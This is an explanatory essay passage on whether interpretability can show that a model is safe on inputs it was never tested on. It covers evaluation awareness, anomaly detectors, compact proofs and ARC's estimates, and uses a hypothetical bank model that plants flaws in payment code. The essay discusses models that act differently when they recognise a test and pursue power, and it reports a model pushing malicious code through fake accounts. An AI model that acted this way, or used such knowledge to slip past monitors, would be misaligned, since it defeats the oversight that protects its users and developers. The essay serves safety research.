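A reader replied that limited predictions may be enough. We can't work out the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but if we know roughly how it chooses them, we can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment, and that changing the result of this check greatly changes its behavior. That would be important to know even if they couldn't predict any single action.

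The reply shows that we can learn something about safety without predicting behaviour in detail. But a simple prediction can still be very demanding. "AlphaZero will win" is a good prediction even if the program occasionally loses, whereas one planted flaw refutes "this model never plants flaws". The reader's example of the check also involves finding that something is present, which even most sceptics think interpretability can do.

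### The defenders' case

Amodei's main argument is that the alternative, looking for deception by talking to a model, is worse. He compares it to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. We may learn something from how they answer, but not enough to rely on. Interpretability should eventually provide a "brain scan" that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including deception and the pursuit of power. Developers would use it together with training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Amodei expects such scans to become an important part of how companies test their most capable models, and says Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

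This ambitious goal still falls well short of proving that a model has no harmful mechanism. If a scan that detects most problems found none, the chance that the model is dangerous would fall by an amount that depends on the detection rate, as in the calculation for a clean search. Amodei also acknowledges that the work is incomplete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. According to Barez and colleagues, methods in late 2026 still explain only a fraction of what models do.

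Defenders can also make the transfer premise easier to satisfy by limiting how the model is used. Someone who uses the pair-comparing network only on whole numbers from 0 to 199 has a sound argument, although the explanation fails on other inputs. Similarly, a bank could restrict its model to requests written by its own staff in a fixed format. This works only if the bank can enforce the limit, for instance by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Such a limit isn't an option for a chatbot that anyone can ask anything, or for a model that reads web pages written by strangers.

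The first complete safety cases for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers don't want, are limited to particular models and uses. Anthropic at first published only sketches, one of which relied on interpretability to rule out sabotage by more capable models. None of the sketches fully succeeded. The company then wrote a complete case as a pilot exercise, restricted to the models and uses of the time. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the result for the model Claude Opus 4. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, and the 60-page report covers nine representative pathways by which the model could contribute to a catastrophe. An argument about nine pathways in known uses needs a much weaker transfer premise than an argument about everything the model might ever do, but it also needs the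 premise that the nine pathways represent all the others well enough.

A third defence treats interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose the bank's explanation fails on up to 3% of inputs in use and, in the worst case, the model plants a flaw each time the explanation fails. If a separate check of the code catches 99% of those flaws, at most 0.03% of requests lead to a flaw in the payment system, so the check makes up for the hundredfold shift. But the 99% rate has to hold for the flaws that occur when the explanation fails. If the bank measured the check on ordinary code, and the inputs on which the explanation fails also produce unfamiliar flaws, the check may catch far fewer.

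Most published work on safety cases already gives interpretability a minor role. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence used in such cases by kind, listing six main references for evidence about a model's internal workings and more than 25 for evidence from behavioural tests.

Barez and colleagues support using interpretability as one layer of defence but oppose treating it as a guarantee. Their best example of its value is a set of models that researchers had trained to hide a deceptive behaviour. Standard behavioural tests missed it, but other researchers could detect it from the models' activations, which is another case of finding something that was there. However, when researchers gave AI agents interpretability tools for investigating models, the tools brought no clear improvement over behavioural tests.

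Barez and colleagues also worry that these tools can fail silently. Developers sometimes add a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to make it more honest. If this stops working on a new kind of input, the model goes back to its old behaviour without any error message. They therefore advise developers to keep checking their tools on data from actual use, and to have the system switch to cautious responses when a safeguard breaks down. With such checks, developers can correct a mistaken transfer premise after deployment. Relying on later correction is reasonable when early failures do little damage, but not when a harm has to be prevented the first time.

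### When a model can tell a test from use

Most differences between testing and use have nothing to do with the harm in question. The bank's customers may write longer messages than the testers did, but that difference probably doesn't single out the inputs where the model would plant a flaw. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, is more dangerous. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave badly on inputs that don't look like one, and the tests leave those inputs out.

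Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test before its release. That figure doesn't measure how often the model was convinced that it was in a test, and it doesn't show whether the thought changed what the model did.

Anthropic has looked for such an influence inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's tests, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal states connected awareness of the test with a concrete choice. The connection was clear in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about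 the size or direction of the effect. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might take a risk because it thinks no one will get hurt. Cheema writes that a safety argument needs evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

Even a clear improvement is hard to interpret without information about the effect. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests because of better training or because of awareness of the tests.

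Suppose a model plants flaws only in runs where it doesn't consider that it might be being tested. If it considers that possibility in 96% of 10,000 clean test runs, only about 400 runs could have revealed the flaws. The bound for runs of that kind is then 3 divided by 400, or about 0.75%, instead of the earlier 0.03%. If the model recognises every test, no run could have revealed the flaws, so there is no bound, however many tests the researchers run.

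One remedy is to make tests more like real use. AISI built a simulated workplace in which models work as programmers for an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in the standard version of the software the simulation was based on. The researchers also ran the simulation with tasks from their own everyday use of a coding model, which helped them separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated setting. But a new model may recognize a test that earlier models did not, so the researchers would have to repeat this work for each new model.

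Interpretability offers another remedy. If researchers can find the part of a model's activations that represents "this is a test", they can change it to "this is not a test" and see whether the model still behaves well. Bad behaviour would reveal a serious problem, while good behaviour would be better evidence than before, depending on how fully the change worked. The model may have different activations for different signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously easy task. If researchers change only one of these activations, the model could still treat the situation as a test.

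## What can carry an explanation to untested inputs

The bank that wants a model to write its payment code needs reason to think that an explanation tested on some inputs also holds for the requests the model will receive. Running more tests of the same kind is a slow way to get that reason. Researchers have also tried using explanations to predict mistakes, checking each new input as it arrives, proving results about whole sets of inputs, and measuring what happens when they change the inputs.

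### Predicting which answers are wrong

If an explanation captures how a model gets answers right, it should help us predict when the model will get them wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. They used five tasks: completing sentences like the ring text, judging whether a price lies between two amounts, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. For each task they made two unfamiliar versions with changes that should not affect how to find the answer, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or rewording the sentences. The model's accuracy fell each time, in one case from 98% to 71%.

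The researchers then tried to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones without looking at the correct answers. They compared several methods:

- *Confidence*: use the probability that the model gives to its own answer.
- *Correctness probing*: train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar inputs.
- *Value probing*: find the part of the activations that carries a variable of the algorithm, and train a classifier to read the variable's value. If the value is unclear, expect a mistake.
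- *Counterfactual simulation*: insert the variable's activation from the new input into runs on familiar inputs, and check whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the text, and the model answers a new text with the second name. We insert the variable's activation from that run into runs on several familiar texts. If the activation encodes "second", the model should now give the second name in each. The more reliably it does, the more we trust its answer to the new text.

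The table gives each method's score on familiar inputs and on changed ones. A score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe uses activations at the last word of the prompt, a common choice. The table gives the best variant of each method that has several.

| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
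|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-type texts: names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency format | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Facts: different worked examples in the prompt | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Exam questions: distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. It helped least with the exam questions. These range from law to algebra and share little besides their multiple-choice format, so the explanation covers only a small part of what the model does.

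This is good evidence that knowing how a model solves a task helps us judge its answers to unfamiliar inputs. But a score of 0.86 means that the wrong answer ranks above the right one in about one in seven pairs. The method also assumes that the model carries the variable in the same place and format on new inputs. If the model reached a right answer by a different mechanism, a case of multiple realization, the swaps could fail and we would wrongly expect a mistake.

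A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is not enough either. Huang and colleagues found that higher IIA generally went with better prediction, but some early-layer variables had high IIA and still predicted poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Checking the reason for each answer

Counterfactual simulation needs an algorithm that researchers have already matched to the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes a more general check. In its main example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In every training example where the diamond stays on camera, it is still in the vault. Later, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, and the model predicts that the cameras will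 still show a diamond. The prediction looks the same as before, but the earlier explanation, that light keeps reflecting off an undisturbed diamond, no longer applies.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag such cases. Researchers explain the model's behaviour in training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its output on each new input. According to the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, one way to check is to test whether the features in the explanation are enough to predict how well the model does on the new input. If they aren't, the model is succeeding for some other reason.

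Checking whether an explanation holds for a request differs from checking whether the request is unusual. The model might write code for the usual reasons even when a customer's request is in a style the bank has never seen, and an ordinary request might trigger a planted flaw. If the bank could reliably detect when the explanation failed and stop the code, it would not need the explanation to hold for every request.

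### What counts as the same reason

The proposal needs a standard for when two outputs have the same reason, and ARC suggests the following approach. Suppose the diamond stays on camera in training for three reasons:

| Reason | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| No one tries to steal it | 99% |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.95% |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.05% |

Researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.1% of cases. They consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases, and flag a new case if any of these sets leaves out its reason. The first two reasons together cover 99.95% of cases, so one set leaves out tampering and the check flags it. The two reasons other than the alarm cover only 99.05%, so every set includes the alarm and the check doesn't flag it.

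The result depends on how finely we divide the reasons, which is the problem of grain again. If we count 100 kinds of alarm, each responsible for 0.0095% of cases, we can leave out any one of them and still cover more than 99.9% of cases. The check then flags every alarm, although nothing in the vault or the model has changed. ARC also notes that the method fails if an explanation can pick out cases arbitrarily, much as the causal abstraction test fails when we allow any alignment map.

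Harmless new reasons are harder to handle. If the model predicts that a guard dog will stop a thief, and no training example involved a dog, the check flags the dog just as it flags tampering. ARC suggests adding a second sensor to the camera, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a dog protects the diamond, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. We could therefore accept a new reason if it affects both sensors through a common cause. ARC set this idea aside until it has a better account of what an explanation is.

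The check can also miss what it is meant to catch if we describe a reason too broadly. Suppose a model always does whatever will gain it the most power, which means writing good code in training and planting a flaw at the bank. Under this description, the model does both for the same reason. ARC's partial answer is that the model always decides to behave well in training, so a narrower explanation can treat that decision as fixed and still account for all the training outputs. That explanation will not account for the output when the decision changes. But this works only if the model did not already plant an occasional flaw in training.

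Progress on the theory has been slow. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 status report by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The organisation has mostly put it aside to work on explaining why models perform well.

### Detectors that look for unfamiliar activations

Other researchers have tried simpler checks that don't require an explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as "Bob". They trained anomaly detectors to learn what activations normally look like on easy questions with Alice-type names,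 then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both types.

One detector scored 0.94 on average for Mistral but only 0.79 for Llama, on the same scale as above. No detector worked for every model and task, and many performed close to chance on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. The detector with these average scores also had easier conditions than the bank would face, because it had access to unlabelled test examples, including the abnormal ones.

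The detector did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, scoring 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. A check on reasons should do this, since the two methods differ even when their answers agree. But the detector may have responded to something else that differed between the two kinds of prompt. In an earlier version of the experiment, all the normal prompts named Alice and all the abnormal ones named Bob, and detectors often did much better, probably because they picked up on the names.

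EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, reports in *mad research update 2* that a detector's success depended largely on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. This suggests that the detectors measure how much the activations differ rather than whether they do different jobs.

### Proving a bound

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP blocks and about 8,000 weights. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them and counting the errors. With eight numbers, the same method would have to cover about 281 trillion inputs.

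An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which inputs we can treat together. The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

In the input 5, 20, 9, 12, the largest number is 20 and the last is 12. The researchers prove that a model is right on this input if it is right on all the simpler inputs that end in 12, have 20 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 9. They therefore need to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case in the group.

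| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first. It proves nothing about 4.7% of inputs, or about 790,000, although the models get only about 13,000 inputs wrong on average.

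This approach avoids much of the dispute about when two computations are the same. The conclusion is about the model's accuracy and is true whether or not the explanation is the best description of the model. A poor explanation only makes the proof longer or the bound weaker. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better bounds in similar proofs, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to judge explanations from any source.

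The main obstacle is that the explanation leaves out small irregularities in each part of the model, which look like noise. In an actual run they mostly cancel out, but unless we can explain why, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one of the shortest proofs, which bounded these errors crudely, the proven accuracy fell to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they have more chances to in a model with many layers.

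A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. "The output is the largest input" is easy to state exactly, but nobody has a formula for "this code contains no planted flaw". Most other work on verifying networks proves only that small changes to one particular input won't change the answer. Hadad and colleagues' guarantees for circuits are similarly local, so they don't cover a new request that is unlike all the chosen inputs.

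### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC now works on a weaker kind of argument, which estimates a model's average behaviour from its weights. ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, as anyone who relies on sampling does.

Suppose we want to estimate what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We check 100 of them and find that 60 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60%. On ARC's approach, we start from a reason to expect about half and use the 100 results only to correct the count for those 100 numbers, which gives an estimate of 50.000001%.

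The second estimate could also be badly wrong, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers have no hidden pattern. ARC accepts this, but holds that any such pattern has a reason, and that we could improve the estimate once we found that reason. If a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, the pattern would be somewhere in its weights, even if no test had triggered it.

So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure. The status report says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to use such structure. It can also be hard to tell from the weights what a network does. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs.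 ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training, as the structure forms.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that finding them is less than 50% likely to be practical.

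Even a perfect estimate of this kind depends on which inputs the model will receive. ARC would learn about those inputs from samples, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to fool us but has not shaped the world's data to do so. This seems reasonable for the bank's ordinary customers but not for attackers, who choose their requests to cause trouble.

### Measuring transfer

The most direct approach is to build a tool on one set of inputs and test it on a set that differs in a known way. Huang and colleagues' probes show how much scores can change between the two. The table gives the average scores of two kinds of correctness probe across the five tasks, before and after the ten changes.

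| Where the probe reads activations | Familiar inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The last word of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| The part that carries a variable of the algorithm | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The two probes are almost equally good on familiar inputs, so testing only on those gives little reason to prefer the second. On the changed inputs, the second does better on average, probably because it reads information that the model uses to reach its answer. The researchers also searched many locations in the model and found that few of the features that predicted correctness on familiar inputs still did so on unfamiliar ones. Those few were largely the same features that affected the answer.

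The averages combine drops of very different sizes. On the price task, the last-word probe fell from 0.96 to 0.84 when the researchers added typos, but to 0.63 when they changed the currency format. On sentences like the ring text, it fell from 0.82 to 0.44 when they reworded the sentences, which is slightly worse than guessing. Reading from a part that carries a variable doesn't prevent such failures, since the second probe fell from 0.91 to 0.67 on the reworded sentences.

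A probe that still works after one change may therefore fail after another. If the bank tests a probe with typos and then receives requests in a new format, it has to assume that the new format is no harder for the probe than the typos were. Measuring transfer also takes labelled examples of the behaviour, which researchers may have to create, as Johnston and colleagues did with their faulty rules. Other researchers had used a probe to detect models trained to misbehave on a trigger, but when Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, it worked much less well.

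### What the bank could rely on

| Approach | What it assumes about sameness | What success establishes | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting mistakes | New inputs use the same variables in the same format | Right answers usually rank above wrong ones | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Checking each input | We can separate usual reasons from unusual ones at a suitable grain | No guarantee yet; simple detectors sometimes work | Llama 3.1 8B |
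| Proof | Only what the proof itself establishes | A minimum accuracy over every input in a stated set | One attention head, about 8,000 weights |
| Measured transfer | The probe's signal means the same on new inputs | A score for the particular changes tested | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

The bank's model is far too large for current proofs, so the bank would have to use the other approaches, which are better suited to catching mistakes than to ruling out sabotage. Suppose a check catches 90% of planted flaws and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. In a million requests with 100 planted flaws, it would catch 90 flaws and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The bank could review all the flagged code, but ten flaws would still get through.

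Those figures also assume that the check works as well in use as it did in testing. That assumption could be false for a model that can distinguish tests from real use, because its activations when it plants a flaw might not resemble anything the researchers measured. An estimate based on the weights would avoid this problem, since it doesn't depend on the behaviour appearing in a test, but nobody can yet make one for a model like the bank's.
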